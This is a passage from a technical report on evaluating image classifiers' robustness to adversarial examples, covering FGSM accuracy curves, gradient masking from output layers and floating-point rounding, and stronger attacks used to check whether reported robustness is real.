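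### The exact curve for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with two classes, the curve can be computed without running an attack. The earlier classifier for 3s and 7s answers "3" when its score, $s = w \cdot x + b$, is positive and "7" when it is negative. Let $y$ be +1 for an image of a 3 and −1 for an image of a 7. The signed score $ys$ is then positive whenever the classifier is right.

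As in the earlier worked example, the decision flips when the budget reaches the image's margin, the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, written $\|w\|_1$. Ignoring clipping, an image of either class therefore stays correctly classified only if

$$\frac{y\,s}{\|w\|_1} > \epsilon$$

The left-hand side is negative if the classifier is already wrong. Accuracy at a given budget is the share of images whose margin exceeds it:

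$$A(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\left\{\, i : \frac{y_i s_i}{\|w\|_1} > \epsilon \right\}$$

Here are five invented images, for a classifier whose absolute weights sum to 20:

| Image | True class | Score | Signed score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.25 |
| B | 7 | −3.0 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| C | 3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| D | 7 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| E | 3 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.05 |

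Clean accuracy is 80%, because the classifier gets E wrong without any attack. Accuracy drops to 60% when the budget reaches 0.02, 40% at 0.08, 20% at 0.15 and zero at 0.25. A tester who used only the budgets 0, 0.1 and 0.3 would see 80%, 40% and 0%, and would not learn how close D is to the boundary.

The accuracy curve never rises, because each correctly classified image becomes misclassified once the budget exceeds its margin and stays misclassified at larger budgets. The curve also doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence. Doubling the weights and the constant $b$ doubles every score, which makes the probabilities more extreme, but it also doubles the sum of the absolute weights, so the margins and the curve stay the same.

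The shape of the accuracy curve near zero epsilon shows how many images lie close to the decision boundary. If margins are spread evenly there, the number of newly misclassified images grows in proportion to epsilon. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) found roughly this pattern in deep networks on ImageNet and MNIST. At small budgets, the error due to FGSM followed a power law with an exponent close to 1, so doubling the budget about doubled the error. In Manchingal's MNIST network, however, doubling the budget from 0.005 to 0.01 increased the loss of accuracy about fivefold, from 0.87 to 4.3 percentage points.

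### The error rates of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues reported error rates at single budgets. Their logistic classifier for 3s and 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images perturbed with a budget of 0.25, so nearly every digit had a margin smaller than 0.25.

On the full ten-digit MNIST test set, with the same budget of 0.25, a shallow softmax classifier, which has no hidden layers, misclassified 99.9% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose hidden units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.1, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. This error rate can't be compared with a modern CIFAR-10 result at 0.1 because of the preprocessing mentioned earlier.

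The MNIST figures are weak evidence that the maxout network was somewhat more robust than the shallow classifier. FGSM is close to the best possible attack on a linear model but only an approximation on a maxout network, so some of the ten-point gap may come from the attack being less effective there. The budget of 0.25 was also very large for the shallow model, because a classifier of this type loses almost all its accuracy at much smaller budgets. Korotkova and Katrutsa found that the accuracy of multiclass logistic regression on MNIST fell from 92.68% on clean images to 85.56% at a budget of 0.01, 16.62% at 0.05 and 0.44% at 0.1.

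### Why a deep network's curve can flatten or rise

On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM's error rate stayed between 63% and 69% as the budget grew from 2/255 to 32/255. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* describes the same plateau in Inception v3, measured on all 50,000 validation images. The smallest budget halved the accuracy, which then stayed about the same until 32/255 and fell slowly to almost zero at 128/255. The paper suggests that large budgets destroy the content of the image, so that people can't recognise it either, which explains the final fall but not the plateau.

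Accuracy can plateau because FGSM measures the gradient only at the starting point. Suppose the correct class leads the strongest wrong class by 2.0 logits, and that along the FGSM direction the lead at first shrinks by 0.5 for every 0.01 of budget. The image crosses the decision boundary at a budget of 0.04. At 0.05, where the lead is −0.5, a hidden unit switches on, and the lead then grows by 0.2 for every 0.01. It returns to zero at 0.075 and reaches 0.5 at 0.1, so FGSM fools the network at a budget of 0.05 but not at 0.1.

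As the budget grows, accuracy rises if more images return to the correct class than leave it, and stays flat if the numbers are about equal. The curve also flattens if the gradient signs computed at the original images stop being useful before the remaining correctly classified images reach the decision boundary.

Kurakin and colleagues recorded a rise in accuracy at a larger budget with a targeted form of the attack, which takes a single step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. An undefended network's accuracy was 78.4% on clean images, 30.8% at 2/255, 27.2% at both 4/255 and 8/255, and 29.5% at 16/255. The test used 50,000 images, so the network classified at least 1,150 images correctly at 16/255 that it had misclassified at 8/255.

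Accuracy against the best attack cannot rise as the budget grows, because an attacker who may change each pixel by 16/255 may also change it by 8/255. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat a success rate that falls with a larger budget as a likely sign of a flaw in the attack. FGSM's flaw is that it always uses the whole budget. The remedy is to count an image as wrong at a given budget if the attack fooled the network at that budget or any smaller one on the grid. The image-by-image record already contains the results needed to do this. In the ImageNet example, the change would lower accuracy at 16/255 from 29.5% to 27.2% or less.

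The plateau varies between ImageNet networks. *Information Security and Privacy in the Digital World* (2024) reports FGSM attacks on three undefended networks, in which the error mostly kept rising until epsilon reached 0.08 to 0.09. The highest error was 97.00% for ResNet-34, 95.46% for GoogLeNet and 94.42% for DenseNet-161. If those budgets refer to brightness from 0 to 1, they equal about 20/255 to 23/255, well inside the range where the Inception curve was flat.

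### Curves from 2025

Korotkova and Katrutsa tested two undefended networks, ResNet-56 and a vision transformer, on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. ResNet-56 is a convolutional network. The vision transformer, a more recent design, divides each image into patches and relates them to one another.

| Budget | On a 0-to-1 scale | ResNet-56 accuracy | Vision transformer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
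| 0 | 0 | 94.37% | 97.28% |
| 8/255 | 0.031 | 50.72% | 22.58% |
| 16/255 | 0.063 | 41.54% | 15.98% |
| 32/255 | 0.125 | 32.60% | 13.24% |
| 64/255 | 0.251 | 20.90% | 12.67% |

The transformer leads on clean images but is far behind at the first attack budget, 8/255, so clean accuracy does not predict the rest of the curve. Nearly all of its accuracy loss occurs between 0 and 8/255, where this grid has no points. Beyond 8/255, its accuracy levels off just above the 10% expected from guessing.

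The accuracy of Manchingal's undefended convolutional network on CIFAR-10 was 20.88% at a budget of 0.01, 9.18% at 0.02, 5.81% at 0.03 and 4.05% at 0.05. At about 0.03, it was some 45 points less accurate than ResNet-56, although their clean accuracies differ by little more than two points. The gap could be due to the architecture, the training or the pixel scale to which each attack applied its budget. A new output layer should therefore be compared with a softmax network that the same team trained and attacked with the same program, not with a softmax curve from another paper.

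Manchingal also tested a random-set neural network, which scores sets of classes as well as single ones. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 93.53% to 63.42% at a budget of 0.005, then barely changed, ending at 60.35% at 0.05. Manchingal presents this as robustness and explains that the network is so confident in many correct predictions that their loss and gradient are zero. But the sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns those images unchanged at every budget. The flat curve they produce therefore doesn't show how close their nearest adversarial examples are.

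### The grey-image limit

At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey square. A classifier that always gives the same output for the same input must then give one answer for the whole test set, so with ten equally common classes it is right 10% of the time. In MNIST's test set, the most common digit is 1, which appears in 1,135 of the 10,000 images, so accuracy under this attack can't exceed 11.35%. Another attack within the same budget may lower it further.

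The same reasoning can apply at smaller budgets. If two images of different classes differ by no more than twice epsilon at every pixel, the attacker can move both to the point halfway between them, where the classifier must get at least one of them wrong. When epsilon is 0.5, every pair meets this condition. On MNIST, few pairs meet it when epsilon is much below 0.5, because one digit nearly always has full ink at some pixel where the other has none.

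At a budget of 0.5, FGSM doesn't produce the grey square, because it moves a black pixel to middle grey only if brightening raises the loss, and a white pixel only if darkening does. Much of the original shape can therefore survive, and accuracy under FGSM may stay above chance even though accuracy against the best attack cannot. Adding 0.5 to the grid takes one extra forward pass per image. If accuracy there is clearly above chance, the attack has missed adversarial examples.

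## How the output layer changes the attack

FGSM uses the model only to get the signs of the input gradient. Part of that gradient comes from the output layer and the rest from the layers before it. A new output layer can therefore change the result of the attack without moving any image further from the decision boundary.

### Splitting the input gradient

The image affects the loss only through the logits, so the chain rule gives

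$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}\,\nabla_x z_k$$

For each class $k$, $\nabla_x z_k$ is a list of the slopes of logit $k$ with respect to each pixel. On MNIST, the ten lists form a 10 × 784 matrix called the Jacobian. The other factor, $\partial L/\partial z_k$, is a single number for each class that multiplies that class's slopes in the sum.

For softmax with cross-entropy, the input gradient of the loss is a sum of the logits' gradients, each multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is $p_k$ for a wrong class and $p_y - 1$ for the correct one, so the gradient always combines a direction that lowers the correct logit with directions that raise the others. Other output layers need not have this property.

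Replacing softmax with another function of the same logits directly changes only the coefficients. The Jacobian depends on the network's weights, so it stays the same until the network is retrained. In published comparisons, researchers retrain the network with the new output layer, which changes the weights and therefore the Jacobian. A difference in accuracy under FGSM between two such networks can therefore come from the coefficients or the Jacobian.

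The pairwise attack of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues uses only the Jacobian, not the coefficients. If a new output function still predicts the class with the largest logit, swapping it in without retraining has no effect on this attack.

### Why a small gradient gives no protection

Multiplying the loss by a positive constant scales the gradient but leaves the sign of every entry the same, so the FGSM step does not change. In Herta and Voigt's radial prediction layer, for example, the loss is a constant, β, times the distance to the correct class's prototype. Changing β on a trained network changes the probabilities but not an FGSM attack that uses this loss.

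The fast gradient sign method takes the same step if the attacker replaces the loss with any function that always rises with it, since the function's slope only multiplies the gradient by a positive number and so leaves its sign unchanged. For example, an attacker can maximise $-p_y$ instead of $-\ln p_y$ and get the same step from the same image.

In the logistic classifier for 3s and 7s, the gradient can become extremely small without any gain in robustness. For the image of a 3, each entry of the gradient was about 0.0024 in size. Multiplying all the weights and the added constant by ten raises the score from 3 to 30 and shrinks the entries to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The margin stays the same, so in exact arithmetic FGSM would work just as well on the rescaled classifier.

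FGSM may fail on a computer because of rounding. If the program uses 32-bit floating-point numbers and computes the gradient as $(p-1)\,w$, it rounds $p$ to exactly 1 at a score of 30. The gradient is then zero, and FGSM returns the image unchanged.

### When the gradient rounds to zero

Suppose there are two classes and the correct logit exceeds the wrong one by $g$. Programs usually subtract the largest logit before exponentiating, so the two exponentials are 1 and $e^{-g}$. In 32-bit arithmetic, their sum rounds to 1 once $e^{-g}$ falls below 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸), which happens when $g$ exceeds about 16.6. The probability of the correct class is then exactly 1, and its coefficient in the gradient is exactly 0.

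The wrong class's coefficient, which is close to $e^{-g}$, stays nonzero up to a much larger gap because the program stores it directly, without subtracting it from 1. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so this coefficient becomes zero only at a gap of about 104. The limit falls to about 87 on hardware or software that replaces subnormal numbers (the tiniest values, which the format stores with reduced precision) with zero.

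| Number format | Gap at which the correct class's coefficient becomes zero | Gap at which the wrong class's coefficient becomes zero |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.6 | 17 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 104 (87 without subnormals) |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 745 (708 without subnormals) |

Between the two limits the gradient is not zero, but some of its signs can be wrong. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the correct logit at a rate of 0.3 and the wrong logit at a rate of 0.1. The attacker should darken this pixel, because that lowers the correct logit by more than the wrong one. Once the correct class's coefficient has rounded to zero, only the wrong class's slope of +0.1 remains, so FGSM brightens the pixel and increases the correct class's lead. A tester who checks only for gradients that are exactly zero will miss this error.

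The limits for the whole gradient can be lower than the table suggests, because backpropagation then multiplies the coefficients by the network's slopes, which may be small. Averaging the loss over a batch is harmless with ordinary gradients, but it can also turn an extremely small one into zero. Summing the loss instead avoids this.

This kind of rounding can also happen with an ordinary softmax output layer. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained softmax classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. The task is easy, and the networks became extremely confident. For ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step of PGD for all 1,000 clear bubbles tested, half of them filled and half empty.

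The zero gradients came from the softmax. One image that produced a zero gradient had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of about 98, while a similar image with a gap of about 37 still produced a non-zero gradient. At a gap of 37, the correct class's coefficient has already rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, leaving only the wrong class's coefficient of about 10⁻¹⁶. At a gap of 98, 32-bit arithmetic can represent that remaining coefficient only as a subnormal number, so whether the coefficient itself becomes zero depends on how the program handles subnormals.

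To fix this, Mahmood and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the difference between the wrong and the correct logit. Its coefficients are +1 and −1 however large the gap between the logits, so they cannot round to zero. They ran both losses with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on two copies of ResNet-20. One was trained only on clear bubbles, and the other was also trained on artificial marks close to the borderline.

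| Training images | Attack loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles | Logit difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Clear and borderline | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Clear and borderline | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

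At 255/255 the attacker can replace the image with any other, so an accuracy of 100% means the attack has failed. But the network trained on clear bubbles seems robust at small budgets, where the attack with the logit difference also fails. The network trained with borderline marks is not robust at these budgets, and its accuracy of 64.7% at 16/255 is entirely due to the attack loss. FGSM with cross-entropy had the same fault on ResNet-20, where it also left some images correctly classified at 255/255.

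Another remedy is to shrink the logits before computing the loss. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) divide the logits by the gap between the two largest, treating that gap as a constant during backpropagation. They then multiply by a factor, recomputed at each step, that makes the coefficient on the difference between the top two logits as large as possible. With two classes, this brings the gap to about 1.28, far from any rounding limit.

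They compared this loss with plain cross-entropy in a 100-step PGD attack on published robust models. For a CIFAR-10 defence based on neural level sets, accuracy at a budget of 8/255 was 79.12% with cross-entropy, 40.12% with the rescaled loss and 40.07% with the simple logit difference. For the other 14 CIFAR-10 models tested at that budget, rescaling lowered accuracy by between 0.6 and 3.2 percentage points.

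Yu and colleagues attribute these gains to smaller rounding errors, but this is doubtful for the smaller gains. Their bound uses a rounding error of 2⁻²³ for 32-bit arithmetic, however small the gradient is. That fits the correct class's coefficient because it is a difference from 1. The wrong classes' coefficients keep their relative precision down to about 10⁻³⁸, so the bound greatly overstates their error. Rescaling the logits also makes the probabilities more even, which changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient. With more than two classes, this would change the attack's step even in exact arithmetic.

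Rounding is sometimes only part of the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined a nearest-prototype classifier with one logit near 0 and the rest near −200. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered its accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%.

### Three reasons for a better score

A classifier with a new output layer can keep more of its accuracy under FGSM because its images lie further from the decision boundary, because rounding has destroyed the gradient, or because the attack loss can rise without changing the predicted class. Only a larger distance to the boundary makes the classifier harder to fool.

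**A larger margin in input space.** Near an image, the smallest budget that lets a wrong class $k$ overtake the correct class is roughly

$$\frac{z_y - z_k}{\sum_i \left|\partial (z_y - z_k)/\partial x_i\right|}$$

A new output layer increases this margin only if training with it widens the gap between the logits more than it steepens their slopes.

Wang and Loog (2022), in *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality*, describe how the output layer could affect where training places the decision boundary. A softmax network that already separates the classes can lower its loss just by enlarging its weights. The probabilities then change more steeply at the boundary and the training images soon have almost no loss, so the boundary hardly moves, even if it passes close to some of those images. SoftRmax, their polynomial replacement for softmax, gives low loss to outputs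 close to a fixed point for each class. Larger weights would overshoot those points, so training has to lower the loss by moving the boundary away from the data. They demonstrate this on two-dimensional toy problems, which makes the mechanism plausible but does not establish how much it contributes in a large network.

The ballot classifiers above show that a softmax classifier's gradient can be lost to rounding. An output layer can make this more likely by producing large gaps between the logits or by passing them through several exponentials and logarithms in a row. The adversarial examples still exist, and changing the attack loss or number format may be enough to find them.

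**An attack loss that rises without an error.** Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, whereas the prediction depends on which class has the largest probability. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, illustrate the difference with two possible outputs of the same classifier. With ten classes, where class 1 is correct, their example can take these values:

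| Output | Class 1 | Class 2 | Each of the other eight | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.21 | Correct |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.71 | Wrong |

If the attacker could reach both outputs, an attack that maximised cross-entropy perfectly would produce A and fail. Better optimisation would not help, because A has the higher cross-entropy.

The range of losses in which this can happen depends on the number of classes, $K$. If the loss is below ln 2, or 0.69, the correct class has more than half the probability, so the prediction must be right. If the loss is above ln $K$, the correct class has less than $1/K$ of the probability, so the prediction must be wrong. Between these limits the prediction can be either right or wrong. The range is 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and 0.69 to 6.91 for ImageNet's thousand. With two classes the limits coincide,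 so a softmax classifier cannot have this problem.

Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker instead maximise $z_k - z_y$ separately for each wrong class $k$ and keep the best result. If the largest value within the budget is positive, the attacker has found an adversarial example, and if it is negative, none exists within that budget. This guarantee holds only for the true maximum, which gradient methods may not reach in a deep network. Even so, a higher value always means the wrong class's score is closer to exceeding the correct class's score. Taking one sign step for each wrong class gives the pairwise attack of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues.

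With other output layers, increasing the loss may not move an image towards a different label, even when there are only two classes. Far from the training data, the softRmax probabilities become nearly equal again. If an image already lies on the outer side of its class, the loss can therefore rise as the image moves away from the boundary. Wang and Loog point out that a gradient attack then pushes the image further out and leaves its label unchanged. They count this as robustness, and argue that it differs from gradient obfuscation because the loss surface is smooth. But this effect does not increase the original image's distance from the boundary, and an attacker who uses a different loss can still move the image towards it.

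### Two prototypes, two attack losses

The following example is original to this report. The network has two inputs and no hidden layers, and its two outputs, $o_1$ and $o_2$, equal its inputs. The inputs can take any value and are not clipped. The prototype of class 1 is at (1, 0) and that of class 2 is at (0, 1), and the classifier chooses the class with the nearer prototype. The decision boundary is the line $o_1 = o_2$.

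The point (1.2, −0.1) belongs to class 1. It lies 0.224 from the prototype of class 1 and 1.628 from that of class 2, so the classifier labels it correctly. The gap $o_1 - o_2$ is 1.3. An attacker who lowers $o_1$ by ε and raises $o_2$ by ε narrows the gap by 2ε, so the label can change when ε exceeds 0.65.

Suppose the attacker uses the loss such a layer trains on, which is the distance to the correct prototype. The point lies to the right of and below (1, 0), so the distance grows fastest when the point moves further right and down. FGSM therefore adds (+ε, −ε), which widens the gap to 1.3 + 2ε. The loss rises, but the point moves directly away from the boundary for any ε.

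Now suppose the attacker treats the two outputs as logits and increases the softmax cross-entropy. The probability of class 1 is 0.786, and the gradient is (−0.214, +0.214). FGSM adds (−ε, +ε), so the gap shrinks to 1.3 − 2ε and the label changes when ε exceeds 0.65. The classifier and its decision rule are the same in both attacks.

A tester might also apply softmax to the negative distances, since the classifier prefers the smallest distance. That attack also fails at this input. The distances to the correct and wrong prototypes have different slopes, and the gradient is about (0.031, 0.045). Both entries are positive, so the step is (+ε, +ε), which is parallel to the boundary. The step raises the loss by shrinking the difference between the two distances, but the gap between the outputs stays at 1.3.

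The point (0.8, 0.1) also belongs to class 1 and lies the same 0.224 from its prototype, but on the side facing the boundary. Its gap is 0.7. Here all three losses give the step (−ε, +ε), and each attack changes the label when ε exceeds 0.35.

| Attack loss | Step from (1.2, −0.1) | Label changes | Step from (0.8, 0.1) | Label changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to correct prototype | (+ε, −ε) | Never | (−ε, +ε) | Above 0.35 |
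| Cross-entropy on the outputs | (−ε, +ε) | Above 0.65 | (−ε, +ε) | Above 0.35 |
| Cross-entropy on negative distances | (+ε, +ε) | Never | (−ε, +ε) | Above 0.35 |

If these two points were the whole test set, accuracy at a budget of 0.7 would be 50% under FGSM with the distance loss and 0% under FGSM with cross-entropy on the outputs. The gradient of the distance has length 1 everywhere except at the prototype, so it never becomes small enough for rounding to cause this difference.

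The distance loss fails because it contains no information about the other class. Its gradient points from the correct prototype towards the current output, whichever side that is on. In this example, the step leads towards the boundary only if $o_1$ is below 1 and $o_2$ is above 0. If the outputs for class 1 were scattered evenly around its prototype, FGSM would push a quarter of them towards the boundary, a quarter directly away from it and half parallel to it. These proportions do not carry over to a real network, where the Jacobian also affects the direction, but the loss still does not depend on where the wrong prototypes are.

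Taking more steps does not solve the problem. Within a budget of 0.7 around (1.2, −0.1), the point furthest from the correct prototype is (1.9, −0.8), at a distance of 1.204. The classifier still labels this point correctly. FGSM reaches it in one step, and BIM ends up there too. The adversarial example at (0.5, 0.6) is only 0.781 from the correct prototype. PGD with a random start would reach this example in about 15% of runs, but a program that keeps only the run with the highest loss would discard it.

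### Why the nearest prototype is the largest output

The two attacks could share a decision rule because of where the prototypes are. Suppose that there are $K$ classes and that the prototype of class $k$ lies on the $k$-th axis at a distance $a > 0$ from the origin, as in the layer of Herta and Voigt. It can be written as $a\,e_k$, where $e_k$ has a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. The squared distance from an output $o$ to this prototype is

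$$\|o - a\,e_k\|^2 = \sum_{i \ne k} o_i^2 + (o_k - a)^2 = \|o\|^2 - 2a\,o_k + a^2$$

The terms $\|o\|^2$ and $a^2$ are the same for every class, so only $-2a\,o_k$ determines which prototype is nearest. For any positive $a$ and any number of classes, this term is smallest for the class with the largest $o_k$, so that class has the nearest prototype. If several classes tie for the largest output, their prototypes tie for nearest.

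Such a layer therefore divides its output space with the same flat boundaries as softmax. Since the rule that picks the class is the same, any real gain in robustness must come from how training changes the weights.

The formula also explains why cross-entropy on the negative distances went wrong. Two negative squared distances differ by $2a$ times the difference between the corresponding outputs, so softmax gives the same probabilities for the negative *squared* distances as for $2a\,o_k$. With two classes, FGSM then takes the same step as with cross-entropy on the outputs. If we take the square root of each squared distance, the probabilities no longer match. The order of the distances stays the same, so the prediction does too, but the signs of the gradient can change.

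The proof requires all prototypes to lie at the same distance from the origin. If the prototypes were at (1, 0) and (0, 2), the output (0.5, 0.9) would have a larger second entry but be nearer to the first prototype, with a squared distance of 1.06 compared with 1.46 to the second. The largest output would then no longer identify the predicted class, so an attacker would have to compare the squared distances.

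## Checking whether a better score means a more robust classifier

FGSM overestimates the robustness of a classifier whose gradient is zero, noisy or misleading, because the step then misses adversarial examples within the allowed perturbation size. Researchers call this condition gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that a defence's design makes unavoidable.

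A tester can detect most masking by running attacks that do not share FGSM's weaknesses. The checks below start with the one that needs the least computation. The tester should also run each check on an ordinary softmax network with the same hidden layers, because an attack that cannot fool an undefended network at a moderate perturbation budget probably has a bug.

### Zero gradients

The first check reuses the gradient that FGSM has already computed. The tester counts the correctly classified images whose gradient is exactly zero in every entry. FGSM returns these images unchanged, so their correct labels are not evidence of robustness.

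Yu and colleagues roughly halved the accuracy under attack of the defence based on neural level sets by rescaling the logits. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that almost every gradient entry in this defence was zero.

A low count rules out only a complete loss of the gradient, since rounding can also leave nonzero entries with the wrong signs.

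### Many small steps

PGD recomputes the gradient after every step:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves each pixel to the nearest value that is both within $\epsilon$ of the original and between 0 and 1. Suppose a pixel was originally 0.05 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, so it can range from 0 to 0.15. If it has reached 0.14 and the next step adds 0.025, $\Pi$ brings it back from 0.165 to 0.15. A later step can still lower it if the gradient changes sign. PGD starts from a random point within $\epsilon$ of the original image, whereas BIM starts from the original image itself.

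With enough steps, PGD rules out the possibility that FGSM failed only because the gradient at the original image was a poor approximation of the gradient further away. Seven steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.07, so at a budget of 0.1 this attack could not reach the point that FGSM reaches. The number of steps times the step size should be at least twice the budget, so that a pixel can reach any allowed value from any starting point.

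Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack fools more images. If it does, the original number was too small. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they expect 100 to 1,000 steps of 1/255 to be enough in most cases, though they cite one case that took a million. They also report that ten random starting points have worked well. An image counts as misclassified if any run changes its label, even if another run reached a higher loss.

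### A loss that follows the decision

More steps do not help if the loss can rise without bringing the image closer to an error. The next check therefore replaces the training loss with the logit difference, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed as an attack loss in 2017:

$$L_{\text{diff}}(x, y) = \max_{k \neq y} z_k - z_y$$

This loss is positive exactly when a wrong class has the largest logit. In the example with the 3, the 5 and the 8, the logits were 4.0, 1.6 and 0.1, so the loss is 1.6 − 4.0 = −2.4, and the attacker has to raise it above zero.

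With an unusual output layer, the $z_k$ in this formula must be the scores used to choose the predicted class. For a layer that picks the nearest prototype, these can be the negative squared distances. The distances themselves would rank the classes backwards, because the predicted class has the smallest distance.

The loss can matter more than the optimiser. Croce and Hein attacked 43 models trained to resist max-norm attacks. The most reliable version of PGD reduced their average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the logit difference. Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein's own variant, halves the step size when progress stalls, and it reduced the average to 54.00% with cross-entropy. Changing the loss therefore lowered average accuracy by more than five times as much as controlling the step size did.

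Croce and Hein also designed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). It divides the logit difference by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so it needs at least three classes. For the three digits this gives −2.4/3.9, or about −0.62, and multiplying every logit by ten leaves it unchanged. Auto-PGD reduced one model's accuracy to 71.40% with cross-entropy, and to 37.54% when it used a version of DLR to target nine wrong classes in turn.

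### Examples from an ordinary softmax model

A transfer attack does not use the new output layer's gradient. The tester runs PGD on the softmax baseline and gives the resulting images to the model under test. If they fool it more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack is missing adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues advise using a source model as similar as possible to the target, and generating examples that the source model misclassifies with high confidence, so that more of them transfer.

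If few adversarial examples transfer from a substitute network to the target, that is only weak evidence that the target is robust, because the two networks may make different mistakes. An attacker who can query the target can reduce this difference by having it label a set of training images and training the substitute on those labels. In *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues tested nine published defences with this approach and with a transfer attack that makes no queries. Seven improved on undefended networks by less than 25%.

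### Attacks that use no gradients

Square Attack, a widely used example, changes patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that move the class scores towards an error, so a misleading gradient cannot affect it. Croce and Hein ran it on k-winners-take-all, a defence that passes on only the largest outputs in each hidden layer and so makes the gradient nearly useless. The network classified 79.28% of clean images correctly. The defence's developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, but the best gradient attack reduced accuracy to 32.34% and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

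Square Attack needs scores that respond to small changes in the input. If softmax rounds the winning probability to exactly 1, most changes don't show up in the score, so the tester should let the attack read the logits. The tester could also use a label-only attack, which searches along the decision boundary using only the predicted class. This kind of attack is harder to block by accident but much slower. Carlini and colleagues do not consider 100,000 queries unusual for a black-box attack.

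They also suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations of each image. Such noise should almost never succeed where a gradient attack has failed.

### Budgets at which the classifier must fail

Because of the grey-image limit, the attacks should reduce accuracy to chance at a budget of 0.5 and to zero at a budget of 1.

SABRE, a defence published at the leading security conference IEEE S&P, failed this check as recently as 2024. It processes images before an adversarially trained network classifies them. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, pointed out that SABRE's reported accuracy at a budget of 0.5 was about 92.66%. On a set of spoken commands, its accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. GPT-4 identified both anomalies when Carlini gave it his group's 2019 checklist and a screenshot of the SABRE paper.

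The cause was a line in the evaluation code that replaced the defence's usable gradient with a poor approximation. After Carlini removed that line and ran 100 steps, accuracy fell to 0% on both MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, and CIFAR-10, at 8/255.

### Combining the results

Different attacks often succeed on different images. If two attacks each leave 60% of the images correctly classified, an attacker who can try both on each image could reduce accuracy to between 20% and 60%, depending on how much their successes overlap. A tester should therefore count an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack within the budget, including plain FGSM and every random start.

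An invented set of results shows how to read the checks together. Suppose a new output layer and a softmax baseline give these accuracies at the same budget:

| Attack | New layer | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, training loss | 72% | 35% |
| PGD, training loss | 70% | 4% |
| Transfer from another softmax model | 41% | 22% |
| Square Attack | 26% | 15% |
| PGD, logit difference | 9% | 4% |
| All attacks together | 8% | 3% |

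The new layer's 37-point lead under FGSM shrinks to 5 points. Against the new layer, PGD with the training loss is barely stronger than FGSM, while transferred examples and random search are much more effective, so the training loss is a poor objective for attacking this layer. The remaining 5 points could be a real gain in robustness, or the attack could still be better suited to softmax.

### Warning signs

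Some results cannot occur if the attacks are working properly. Most of those in the table below come from a list of five by Athalye and colleagues. The only one of the five not in the table is an attack with no limit on its budget that still leaves some images correctly classified.

| Warning sign | Why it points to a failing attack |
|---|---|
| One step fools more images than many steps | A many-step attack can reach every point that the single step can |
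| A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack | A white-box attacker could ignore the weights and run the black-box attack |
| Random noise does as well as the attack | The gradient is giving the attacker no useful information |
| Accuracy stays flat, above chance, as epsilon grows | A larger budget permits every smaller change and many more |

A warning sign means the attack has a problem, but the output layer may not be the cause. One step can beat many because the tester chose too small a step size. FGSM's curve can flatten on an ordinary softmax network, as it did for Inception v3, so a flat curve under PGD is much stronger evidence of masking. On MNIST, Square Attack beat both versions of Auto-PGD on eight of the nine models that Croce and Hein tested. Several of the gaps were only one or two percentage points, which suggests that the gradient attacks had missed only a few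 images.

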